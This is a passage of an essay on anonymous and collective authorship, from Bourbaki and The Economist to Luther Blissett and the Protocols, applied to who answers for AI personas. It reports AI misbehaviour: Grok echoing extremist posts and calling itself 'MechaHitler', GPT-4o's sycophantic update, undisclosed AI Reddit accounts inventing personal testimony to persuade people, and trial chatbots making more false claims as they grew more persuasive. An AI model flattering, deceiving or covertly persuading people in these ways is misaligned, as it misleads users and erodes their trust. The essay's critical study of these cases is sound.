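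A reader who suspected a mistake in Bourbaki could check the proof without finding out who had written it. But a proof can't show that the group chose the right subject. The mathematician Paul Halmos, in a signed review, criticised the volumes on integration for concentrating on a class of spaces that did not suit probability theory. His criticism led Bourbaki to add a chapter dealing with the problem, without anyone questioning or punishing a member.

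### The Economist

The Economist, a British weekly, has left its articles unsigned since 1843, when its founder, James Wilson, wrote nearly all of the first issues and called himself "we". According to its website, anonymity was first a way for one person to seem like many, and it now lets the paper's writers speak with a shared voice.

All editorial staff may attend the weekly meetings that debate the paper's opinion pieces. A research department checks every article against original sources and raises queries with the writer or editor. If they disagree, the relevant editor decides. Any member of Bourbaki could veto a text, but a weekly paper could hardly work by unanimous consent.

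Collective authors seem united partly because their members are unnamed. In The Independent's *So what's the secret of 'The Economist'?*, a former writer for the paper remembered a foreign editor who fiercely supported the Vietnam War while its Paris correspondent was a Trotskyist. Anonymity also hides who might gain from an article, since readers can't look up an unnamed contributor's shareholdings. Talking Biz News quotes Angel Arrese, a Spanish professor who studied the practice and found that it let The Economist use well-known contributors who would not have written under their own names.

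The Economist manages its journalists' conflicts of interest internally. Its editor-in-chief keeps a register of their interests, and a journalist who breaks the rules on conflicts can lose their job. People who join from partisan political jobs cannot write for a while about politics in the country where they held those jobs. Trustees must approve the choice of editor, and no shareholder can cast more than 20 per cent of the votes at a general meeting. Readers have to trust the editor, whose identity they know, to use the register.

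People with a complaint about an unsigned article also know that they can sue the paper. In 2004 The Economist apologised and paid damages to Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, and his father over an article about a state investment company. The case did not depend on who had written the article. The paper's anonymity is weakening in some formats because listeners can recognise a voice. Kluth (2008), in *Why The Economist has no bylines*, listed podcasts and readers' letters among the exceptions when he was a correspondent there.

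### A name that anyone could use

Activists in Bologna took the opposite approach in the mid-1990s, when they invited anyone to write, perform or play pranks as "Luther Blissett", a name borrowed from a British footballer who had played for AC Milan. *What Matter Who's Speaking?*, a chapter on anonymous authorship, describes the result as an "open reputation". Each user gained whatever authority earlier users had given the name, and added to it or damaged it.

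The founders of the Blissett name spread false stories about its origin so that nobody would connect it with them. In one hoax, Blissett published a book under the name of the anarchist writer Hakim Bey that mixed old Bey texts with speeches by Stalin and invented passages. Left-wing reviewers praised it. When the truth came out, the publisher threatened to sue for breach of copyright.

The only real rule was that people using the name Luther Blissett would try to stop anyone from spreading racist, sexist or fascist material under it. They could not exclude such a person, who would have had as much right to the name as they did. They could only denounce the material, and they would have had to do that as Luther Blissett too. The name probably stayed tied to the same politics because few people outside its users' political circle wanted it.

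Several of the founders wrote a historical novel, *Q*, as Blissett. It was published in 1999, eighteen years before the anonymous posts signed "Q", and sold more than 250,000 copies. Because the novel had a publisher, there was a firm to contact, which was unusual for Blissett's work. At the end of 1999 many of the Italian founders gave up the name in what they called a ritual suicide, though others were free to keep using it. These founders later described themselves as the only central committee whose aim was "to lose control of the party".

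### The Invisible Committee in court

If a group refuses to say who its members are, the state may decide for it. In 2007 the French publisher La Fabrique issued *The Coming Insurrection*, an attack on capitalist society signed by "the Invisible Committee". The contributors denied being authors and called themselves "scribes of the situation" who had merely put in order what people were saying in bars and bedrooms. Their recommendations included blocking transport links.

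In the autumn of 2008 someone hung metal bars on the power lines of several French high-speed railways, delaying many trains. On 11 November police raided the village of Tarnac and arrested Julien Coupat, whom they suspected of having written the book. Statewatch's *The Tarnac affair* is highly critical of the evidence. The officers who said they had followed Coupat on the night of the sabotage recorded a drive of 26 kilometres in under ten minutes on small country roads. A witness who said he had heard Coupat call for armed insurrection later told a television channel that he had made this up because the police had threatened him.

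A 2015 research note from the Gendarmerie nationale, a French police force, calls the book the cornerstone of the accusation and observes that nobody had ever prosecuted the book itself. It was on open sale. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, the deputy Sergio Coronado held up a copy in parliament and said that 60,000 citizens had read it. French press law makes a publisher the first person liable for a criminal text, so prosecutors could have charged the publisher if they thought the book was a crime. Instead, they used it as evidence that Coupat had a terrorist motive for damaging a railway.

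Prosecutors accepted that *The Coming Insurrection* was a collective work but named Coupat as its main writer, although he had repeatedly denied it. In June 2015 more than two hundred writers, artists and others each claimed to be the real author in a signed statement, which Verso Books published in translation as *I am the author of The Coming Insurrection* (2015). One of Coupat's co-defendants also claimed that year to have written the book, apparently seriously.

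An investigating judge dropped the terrorism label in August 2015. The Paris appeal court agreed, because the bars could not have derailed a train and the defendants' actions showed no terrorist purpose, whatever the book contained. The Cour de cassation (2017), France's highest criminal court, said on 10 January that the appeal judges had required more than the law does, but it let their decision stand.

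On 12 April 2018 the trial judge, Corinne Goetzmann, called the "Tarnac group" a fiction. The court acquitted all the defendants of sabotage, rioting and conspiracy. It convicted Coupat and his partner, Yildune Lévy, of refusing to give DNA samples but imposed no penalty. CrimethInc.'s *The Tarnac Verdicts* (2018), an account by an anarchist collective, adds that Christophe Becker received six months' probation over false identity papers and a 500-euro fine for refusing to give DNA. The German weekly Jungle World (2018) concluded that it is not illegal to romanticise revolution.

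Coupat spent almost ten years under suspicion, partly because investigators wanted a leader and he was the one they had found. The German courts that jailed editors of *Vorwärts* at least punished men who had agreed to answer for the paper.

### Many hands

Bovens's phrase for the general difficulty, "the problem of many hands", comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Thompson (1980) argued that it is hard even in principle, and not only for outsiders, to say who is morally responsible for a government's decisions. Braham and van Hees divide the problem in two. In a "responsibility void", people's combined actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. With "fragmented responsibility", several people are responsible, but for different features of the outcome.

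In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and judged it the most tyrannical kind of rule, because it leaves no one to ask for an explanation. She still held individual officials responsible. In an earlier essay on dictatorship, she pointed out that a court tries a person, and can ask anyone who claims to have been a cog in a machine why he became one.

The usual reply to the problem is to hold the whole institution responsible. That avoids blaming an individual unfairly and reaches the party best able to pay compensation and make changes. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be a moral agent. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks little depends on the answer, because a court can fine a company either way. He objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because its members are then all equally guilty or all excused,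 and none has much reason to behave better.

He also thinks that individuals have weaker excuses than they suppose. The excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" would also clear every other member. An executive who did not know what a subordinate was doing may still be at fault if mistakes of that kind were likely. Even so, after a great disaster the individual faults may add up to much less than the harm.

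Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, proposes naming particular people to oversee an organisation's structure and correct it, so that everyone will know whom to blame if it fails again. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding names in sentences such as "information was not shared", which left reformers unable to tell whose job to change. His overseers must be both independent and well informed, but these requirements conflict because the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it.

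### The hands behind Grok

Readers have long accepted hidden help from ghostwriters. Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100*, recalls that the American politician Kristi Noem blamed a ghostwriter for a claim in her memoir that she had met North Korea's dictator. When Vanderbilt University used ChatGPT to write students a message of sympathy after a shooting in 2023, students blamed the university, and it apologised. A named author can try to shift the blame, but critics know whom to question first.

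An AI persona's words depend on many people besides its developer and operator. The developer trained the model on texts by millions of people, many of whom don't know their writing was used, and the persona responds to what users say.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that answers people on the social network X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, which also owned X, said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and evaded the usual review. The company did not name the person. It began publishing Grok's instructions and promised a round-the-clock monitoring team.

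In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that new instructions, in force for sixteen hours, had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Some of those instructions told it not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Users wrote the extremist posts, xAI's staff told Grok to imitate their tone, and training gave it the ability to do so fluently. This is closer to fragmented responsibility than to a responsibility void. For the staff to be responsible under Thompson's test, they need only have foreseen that a bot told to match the tone of posts on X would sometimes match the worst of them, not that it would use that particular phrase.

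The public could hold xAI responsible as a whole, and the company apologised and withdrew the instructions. But outsiders could not learn who had approved them or what the monitoring team had been doing.

### Rules that developers publish

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its *Model Spec* in May 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Both documents explain whose instructions the model should follow when the developer, the operator and the user want different things. Under Anthropic's constitution, an operator can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

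Bourbaki's members argued over every line before publication, though historians can't find the group's most famous rule in writing. An AI developer, by contrast, may publish a long document of rules and then release a model that answers millions of people with no human reading the answers first. Claude's Corner is a rare exception, because staff see each essay before it appears. Training is supposed to turn the rules into habits, much as a Bourbaki member learned to write like Bourbaki.

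For AI personas, the nearest equivalent to a Bourbaki congress is the review before a model's release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It then admitted that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but it had gone ahead because users in trials liked the new version. Under Bourbaki's rules, any one of those testers could have stopped the release. Giving every tester a veto would slow releases badly, as vetoes slowed Bourbaki, and a company with competitors is unlikely to accept that. It could still give a veto to a few people whose pay does not depend on the release date.

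Published rules did help in this case. OpenAI's *Model Spec* already prohibited sycophancy, so critics could point to a broken promise as well as to behaviour they disliked. Anyone can check for such breaches by asking a chatbot the same question many times and comparing its answers with the rules. But a rule is much weaker evidence than a proof, because a chatbot that follows it in a thousand tests may break it in the next conversation, whereas a proof either works or doesn't. Many rules also leave room for judgement, so it is hard to tell when the model has broken them.

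Outsiders usually can't see the training data, the unpublished test results, the objections that managers overruled or an operator's private instructions. Bourbaki's archive in Paris holds old drafts and records of its meetings, but readers never needed them to judge a theorem. A developer's internal records matter more because users can't check much of what they receive any other way. An outside inspector with access to those records would come closest to Thompson's overseer, but if the developer pays the inspector's firm, the conflict between knowledge and independence returns.

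### One persona, many agents

An operator can run many AI agents under one name, with one looking for topics, another writing, a third checking facts and a fourth posting. This arrangement could closely resemble The Economist's, and also Bourbaki's if the last agent can refuse to post. Because agents don't tire, they could review a draft through many versions.

Bourbaki's method relied on members who knew different things. If five readers each miss a certain kind of error one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. Five copies of the same model may well miss the same errors, in which case the extra copies add almost nothing. Giving them different instructions may help a little. Using checkers built on other developers' models should help more, though models trained on similar texts may still miss the same errors. A human reader, even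 one who knows less than the models, has different gaps in knowledge, which was the point of Bourbaki's motto.

Suppose the persona publishes a false accusation against a doctor. The first agent found a rumour and labelled it unconfirmed. The second dropped the label to save space. The third checked only names and dates, as instructed, and the fourth posted whatever the third passed. No agent set out to lie, and none can pay damages or feel shame. If somebody kept the logs, investigators could trace the mistake from one agent to the next, which they could not do with an unrecorded conversation in a newspaper office. They would find a fault in the arrangement, so the person to question is whoever connected the agents and decided that nobody needed to check whether the claims were true.

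That person is hard to identify if the persona works like Luther Blissett and anyone may run a copy of it. Each copy has as good a claim to the character as the original, and the copies may learn from each other's posts. An operator who publishes the instructions for strangers to use can ask them to keep out racism or fraud, but can't enforce it. If a stranger's copy cheats someone, the stranger is responsible for the fraud and the original operator at most for making it easy. A victim who can't find the stranger may be tempted, like the French police, to pursue the person they can find.

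## Judging the argument when the author is unknown

If the public can answer what an author wrote, perhaps nobody needs to find the author. Readers could reject bad arguments and accept good ones without asking who made them. Naming, suing and shaming all require a person, but answering an argument does not, so in principle it should work as well on an ownerless persona as on a signed column.

Judging an argument on its merits when the author is unknown works in practice only if readers can check the claims. One of Bourbaki's proofs is about as easy to check as any text can be, but most influential writing is harder. Opponents also need somewhere to reply where the same readers will see them, and enough time to do it before those readers vote or spend their money. Their reach must be roughly comparable too, because readers who never see the reply are left with only the original.

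### Publius and Brutus on federal judges

Between January and March 1788 a writer called "Brutus" used the New York Journal to attack the federal courts that the proposed Constitution would create. In *Brutus XV*, printed on 20 March, he predicted that the Supreme Court would be above every other part of the government and "subject to no controul". The judges would decide what the Constitution meant, including how much power Congress had, and nobody above them could correct a mistaken reading. Congress could not cut their pay, and he thought it could remove them only for crimes, not for bad rulings. English judges were independent too, he wrote, but they had to apply whatever laws Parliament passed and never set one aside as unconstitutional. Brutus feared that American judges would have the same independence without that limit, and would use it to enlarge the federal government at the expense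 of the states.

Hamilton answered as Publius, beginning with *Federalist* 78. The courts would command no soldiers and spend no money, he wrote, and would have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". He argued that judges who refused to apply an unconstitutional law would be putting the will of the people, as recorded in the Constitution, above the will of the people's agents in Congress, without placing themselves above Congress. Brutus had also warned that judges would interpret the "spirit" of the Constitution however they liked. As the University of Louisville's *On the Judiciary* explains, Hamilton replied in number 81 that they could not disregard its text, and that Congress could impeach them if they tried to take over its powers.

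Anyone with a copy of the Constitution, which the newspapers had printed, could test much of this. The text protects judges' pay and does not let Congress overturn their reading of it. Readers could see that the two writers mostly agreed on the wording and disagreed about what judges would do with it. They didn't need to know that Brutus was most likely Robert Yates, as the introduction to *Brutus 15* suggests. Yates was a New York judge, so he may have had reasons to dislike a rival set of courts. Knowing that might have made readers check his quotations more carefully, but it would not have changed the quotations.

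Even here the conditions were only partly met. *Federalist* 78 came out on 28 May, ten weeks after *Brutus XV* and several weeks after New Yorkers had voted for delegates to their ratifying convention. The delegates had time to weigh both sides, but the voters who chose them did not. Publius also appeared in more newspapers than Brutus, and he is still more widely cited. Slonim, a scholar of the Constitution, observes that legal textbooks regularly cite *Federalist* 78 and almost never mention the essays it was answering. Yet Brutus predicted better on at least one point. Hamilton thought the threat of impeachment would be enough to keep judges within bounds, but the Senate has never removed a Supreme Court justice.

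### A bestseller that nobody had written

*Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* appeared anonymously in London in October 1844. It argued that everything from the solar system to human beings had developed under natural laws, without a separate act of creation for each species. The first 1,750 copies sold out quickly, Prince Albert read the book aloud to Queen Victoria, and British readers had bought more than 20,000 copies by 1860.

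The author was Robert Chambers, an Edinburgh publisher whose firm sold educational books to a largely churchgoing public. His wife copied out the manuscript so that nobody would recognise his handwriting. A friend, Alexander Ireland, passed it to the publisher, John Churchill, who did not know who had written it. If the authorities had forced Churchill to talk, he could have named only Alexander Ireland.

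Adam Sedgwick, a clergyman and professor of geology at Cambridge, attacked the book over 85 pages of the *Edinburgh Review* in July 1845. Among other things, he argued that the oldest known fossil fish were not the simplest kind, as the theory required. Other critics mocked the author for believing an amateur who thought he had produced living mites with electricity. The *Edinburgh Review* did not print its contributors' names, so Sedgwick's review was anonymous too, although many readers knew he had written it.

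Chambers replied before the end of the year with *Explanations*, another unsigned book, which took up the geological objections and complained that specialists were too absorbed in their own fields to judge a general theory. Because geologists could check his claims about fossils and both sides could publish, he corrected mistakes in later editions of *Vestiges*. His critics were right about many details but wrong to reject his main claim, that species descend from earlier ones. Chambers had no good explanation of how species change, and Sedgwick went on denying descent even after Charles Darwin supplied a better explanation in 1859.

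Most buyers could not examine a fossil fish for themselves, so they had to decide whom to trust, and they guessed at the author. Suspects included Prince Albert, the geologist Charles Lyell and the mathematician Ada Lovelace. Sedgwick told Lyell that he suspected a woman, partly because the writing was so graceful. Rumour eventually settled on Chambers, who gave up a chance to become Lord Provost of Edinburgh in 1848 because of it. In 1854 David Page, a geologist who had worked for his firm, named him publicly. Chambers never confirmed it. Asked why, he is said to have pointed to the house where his eleven children lived and answered that he had eleven reasons. Ireland disclosed the secret in the twelfth edition in 1884, thirteen years after Chambers died.

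### A forgery that survived its exposure

In 1903 a Russian newspaper printed *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which purported to be the secret minutes of Jewish leaders planning to rule the world. No such meetings took place, and nobody knows for certain who wrote the text. After the First World War it spread in translation. In May 1920 The Times of London asked whether it could be genuine and called for an inquiry.

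The Times answered its own question in August 1921. Philip Graves, its correspondent in Constantinople, had obtained a French book from a Russian exile. It was a satire on Napoleon III, published in 1864 by the lawyer Maurice Joly as an imaginary conversation between Machiavelli and Montesquieu, and it had nothing to do with Jews. Graves printed passages from it beside passages from the *Protocols*, and many matched almost word for word. About two-fifths of the *Protocols* comes from Joly.

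This refutation was unusually strong, since any reader could compare the passages, and a Swiss court also found the text to be a forgery in 1935. But people who wanted to believe the *Protocols* went on believing them. The carmaker Henry Ford, whose newspaper promoted them in the United States, had said a few months before Graves's articles that "they fit in with what is going on", as if it hardly mattered who had written them. Adolf Hitler claimed in *Mein Kampf* that newspapers' efforts to expose the forgery were the best proof that the text was authentic. Publishers in many countries still print the *Protocols*.

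Some of the failure follows from the conditions above. A reader in Detroit or Munich could come across the *Protocols* without ever seeing The Times. The people the text accused had less reach than its promoters, and after 1933 they had almost none in Germany. Nor could they prove that they had never held a secret meeting, since no group can. The case also shows a further condition. Enough readers must be willing to change their minds when given a good answer, and neither Graves nor anyone else could supply that willingness.

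The missing author also did more damage here than in the other two cases. Brutus and Chambers offered reasons, which readers could weigh without knowing who wrote them. The *Protocols* were presented as a confession. They were evidence of a plot only if the plotters had written them, so readers needed to know who the author was.

### "This happened to me"

Even an honest person who says "this happened to me" gives other people little to go on except their word. To judge it, a listener wants to know whether the speaker was there, could have seen what they describe, stands to gain by inventing it, and has told the truth before. Courts let the other side ask such questions in cross-examination. Sometimes a third person can vouch for a speaker without naming them, as the historian Ann Little did when she made an anonymous professor write from a university email address. Without cross-examination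 or someone to vouch for the speaker, the listener has little basis for deciding whether to believe the story.

In r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They award a "delta" to any reply that shifts their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. Their write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that language models wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post and another model picked the best. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

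404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that these accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some of which included life stories. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape. Another wrote "as a Black man" to criticise the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen the harm that talk of "men vs women" does to vulnerable people. Other users could dispute the accounts' opinions, but they had no way to disprove the claim of rape, and most decent people would not have tried.

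Users gave deltas to about 3 per cent of human replies. The AI earned them for 17 per cent of its comments when it saw only the post, and 18 per cent when a model had also guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A version trained to imitate the forum's style earned them for 9 per cent. Nobody in the forum said they suspected that AI was writing the comments.

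These figures may overstate the effect. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. Awarding a delta also takes almost no effort, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new opinions a week later. The write-up does not mention the invented identities or compare comments that used one with comments that didn't, so readers cannot tell how much the false testimony contributed.

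The researchers who ran a secret AI experiment on Reddit spent months guessing strangers' ages and politics, and they did not put their names on the write-up. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the forum's moderators and the university withheld the names, citing privacy, and that the researchers declined to answer questions sent to a pseudonymous email address. According to the AI Incident Database, the researchers had identified themselves to the moderators after the experiment.

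The researchers were anonymous to the public but not to everyone who could hold them to account. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes a formal warning to the lead researcher. Reddit's chief lawyer announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. These steps came too late to protect the people they had deceived. The faculty's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

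The experiment also harmed the forum as a place to exchange arguments. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" If members lose that trust, they have less reason to change their minds when they read a good argument, even one written by a person.

### What the large trials measured

Other researchers have tested AI persuasion on people who agreed to take part. In the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average condition moved them 9.4 points further than a control group that had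 no persuasive conversation.

Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual is widely feared, but it added less than half a point on average. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence helped most, and was 27 per cent more effective than telling it to be persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring, but no clear benefit from interaction. The British trial was much larger, so it probably deserves more weight on interaction.

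Hackenburg's team used an AI model to check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate. But the chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78 per cent of the time under other instructions, but only 62 per cent when told to rely on information. In the most persuasive set-ups, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which nearly 30 per cent were inaccurate. This comes to six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average set-up. Lying did not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better.

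Chatbots have also moved people's views of real candidates. Experiments before the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland paired voters with chatbots that argued for one candidate. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, reports that the American sample was 2,306 people and that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. These participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

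A debate is a poor test of an argument when one side argues far better than the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 typed conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000.

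| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 points |

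The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Brutus and Publius could not have had this problem because both wrote by hand.

People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether listeners thought their partner had made things up had almost no connection with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People also felt they had learned something from false claims about as often as from true ones. This undermines the first condition, that readers can check the claims, since in a live conversation they evidently don't. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen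 from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

### Who can reply to a private conversation?

In 1788, newspaper readers and writers could follow both sides because everyone saw the same printed words. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that a local candidate closed a hospital ward. The candidate never hears the accusation, so can't correct it, and the next voter to ask may get a different version. The voter can argue back, but must do so alone. Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take well over an hour, and the median conversation in the 2026 trial lasted about 14 minutes.

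Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that the labour of profiling people and writing to each of them used to limit tailored campaigns, and that language models may remove this limit. Even if tailoring adds little persuasive power, it adds secrecy, because no opponent can answer a million different messages.

So far, though, this may happen less than the trials suggest. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters, all existing users, to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against its users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely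 people's answers vary. Among people who had used the ordinary version, a single open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36. In a ballot on the payment, the difference would have been about 1 percentage point for the quiet version and 21 for the open conversation.

The hidden version raised the subject in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Users who saw the argument more often did not change their minds more. Users also rated the hidden version as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it. The participants were paid and knew they were in a study, and the instructions were deliberately mild, so a determined company might persuade more people. A persona that people follow for its political opinions would also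 have more chances to make its argument than an assistant they ask about recipes.

Velez and colleagues add that hidden persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so the repeated questioning that can test a developer's published rules could also detect it. This would restore some of the shared record that is lost when conversations are private. This questioning works best on a company's public chatbot. With an anonymously operated persona, outsiders first have to find out that it is an AI, and the Zurich accounts went four months without anyone noticing.

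Knowing something about the speaker can protect listeners too. Labels that say only that AI wrote a message barely change how persuasive it is. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) had ChatGPT argue against people's economic misconceptions and found that it was less convincing to those who had reason to think it politically biased. Readers seem to use information about whose side a speaker is on, which a hidden operator withholds.

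### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same private conversation can also do good. Chatbots have been better at changing minds than researchers long expected. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, describes the long-standing belief that facts rarely change people's political opinions and may even harden them. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, more than the open conversation in their own study did.

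One likely reason is that a chatbot can respond to the particular evidence that a person finds convincing, whereas Graves's articles gave everyone the same answer. A chatbot could show a believer in the *Protocols* the matching passages from Joly, then answer each objection they raised. It would also reach people who would never have bought The Times. The trials suggest that some believers are easier to persuade than Ford and Hitler were, although the participants had agreed to have the conversation.

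The technique can also promote falsehoods, however. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which chatbots talked people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them. Since listeners rarely notice which claims are false, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on the people who build and deploy the AI. A chatbot may patiently correct a believer in the *Protocols* or patiently defend the forgery, depending on instructions that someone else wrote and that the believer cannot see.

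## Acting against the work, or treating the persona as a legal person

Authorities who could not reach an author, or preferred to spare him, could still act against his book. In the fifteenth century the Archbishop of Toledo condemned a treatise on confession by the Spanish theologian Peter d'Osma. *Books Condemned to be Burnt* reports that Osma's professorial chair was burned with the book, but he was not. Courts can also proceed against ships and companies when no individual will answer. Both approaches require getting hold of something, which is harder with an AI persona than with a crate of pamphlets.

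### Burning, banning and seizing books

Public burning destroyed few copies and depended on a cooperative crowd. In December 1763 Parliament ordered the London hangman to burn number 45 of the *North Briton*, an unsigned paper in which John Wilkes had attacked the king's speech. Spectators pelted the officials and rescued the paper. That year the French writer Denis Diderot claimed that printers' workmen said "Good, another edition!" when they heard the crier announce a condemned book.

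The Catholic Church tried to ban whole bodies of work. The University of Paris published a list of forbidden books in 1544, and Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. These lists named authors as well as titles, so they could ban a writer's future books in advance.

Germany's *Imperial Press Law* of 1874 made editors liable and also let the police seize copies. Under Article 23, the police needed no judge's order if a work lacked the required name of its printer or editor, or if it seemed to commit certain crimes, such as insulting the Kaiser. They could therefore seize a pamphlet just because it lacked a printer's name, without knowing who had written it. They had twelve hours to pass the case to the public prosecutor, who had twelve more to apply to a court. The court had to decide within a day, and if no confirmation came within five days, the police had to return everything.

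Article 27 let the police seize copies meant for distribution and the printing plates, but not a reader's own copy. A printer could ask the police to break up the type instead of taking it away. The police had to mark the offending passages and leave any separate supplement that contained nothing illegal. While the seizure lasted, anyone who knew of it and reprinted those passages risked six months in prison.

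### What suppression achieved

The results depended largely on whether the censors controlled the places where printers worked. Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert (2022), in *The unintended consequences of censorship*, counted editions by banned and unbanned authors in European printing towns before and after a local Index appeared. Printing of the banned authors fell. Printers in towns near the place that issued the list complied more, perhaps because they knew the list better or had more to fear. The figures cover only printing, so they exclude smuggled and handwritten copies.

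In Italy, censorship may have done damage well beyond the banned books. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, studied scholars at Italian universities and academies. The median published scholar there had 93 publications in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749, while the median for Europe as a whole hardly changed. In their economic model, writers build on the books they can find and choose between safe and risky subjects. Banning 18 per cent of the risky books cut the share of authors who wrote them from 52 to 29 per cent. Without censorship, average output per scholar in the model is 43 per cent higher, measured on a logarithmic scale. About half of the loss came from talented people moving to safer subjects. These estimates depend on the model, since nobody can observe an Italy without the Index.

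University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* notes that forbidden books went underground or came from presses beyond the censors' reach. Burrows's *Forgotten Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (2017) describes a Swiss firm, the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel, which could trade in almost anything because it operated in a principality under Prussian rule. Rousseau had taken refuge in the same principality after publishing *Émile*. Censorship also drove people away. Becker and colleagues find that German towns that defied the Index attracted more of the country's famous thinkers.

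Germany's Social Democrats had a similar experience. A law in force from 1878 to 1890 banned their newspapers, so the party printed a weekly in Zurich, and later in London, and smuggled it into Germany. Its vote fell from about 437,000 in 1878 to 312,000 in 1881, but reached 1.4 million in 1890. The ban may have hurt the party at first. The party could still stand for election, so it is hard to say how much the smuggled paper contributed to the recovery.

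A weak ban can also draw attention to a book. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) examines recent removals from schools and libraries, which affected more than 1,600 titles between 2021 and 2022. George Mason University's *Book bans are not what they seem* (2025) reports that circulation of the top 25 banned titles rose by 12 per cent. A school board can remove a book from its own schools, but it cannot stop other libraries from lending it to people who have just heard of it.

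### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

An AI persona has several parts that someone could try to take away.

| Part | Who can take it away | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| The account | The platform | The instructions, the model and any followers on other services |
| The instructions | The operator, or a court that can reach the operator | Copies that other people have kept |
| A model that only its developer can run | The developer | Imitations on other models |
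| A model that anyone can download | Nobody | Everything |

Suspending an account is like emptying one newsagent's shelves. When Meta removed "Jessica Foster", an invented soldier, the operator kept everything needed to start again. Withdrawing a model is closer to seizing the printing plates, and a developer that has not released its model's weights can withdraw it more thoroughly than the German police could seize plates.

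OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on its second attempt. It had restored the model in August 2025 after users complained, but in January 2026 it announced that it would remove it on 13 February. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that the model's eagerness to please had contributed to suicides. OpenAI's stated reason was that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, so the withdrawal was not a penalty. Given the size of ChatGPT's user base, that share could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Users signed petitions and flooded the chat during a live interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but the company went ahead with the removal.

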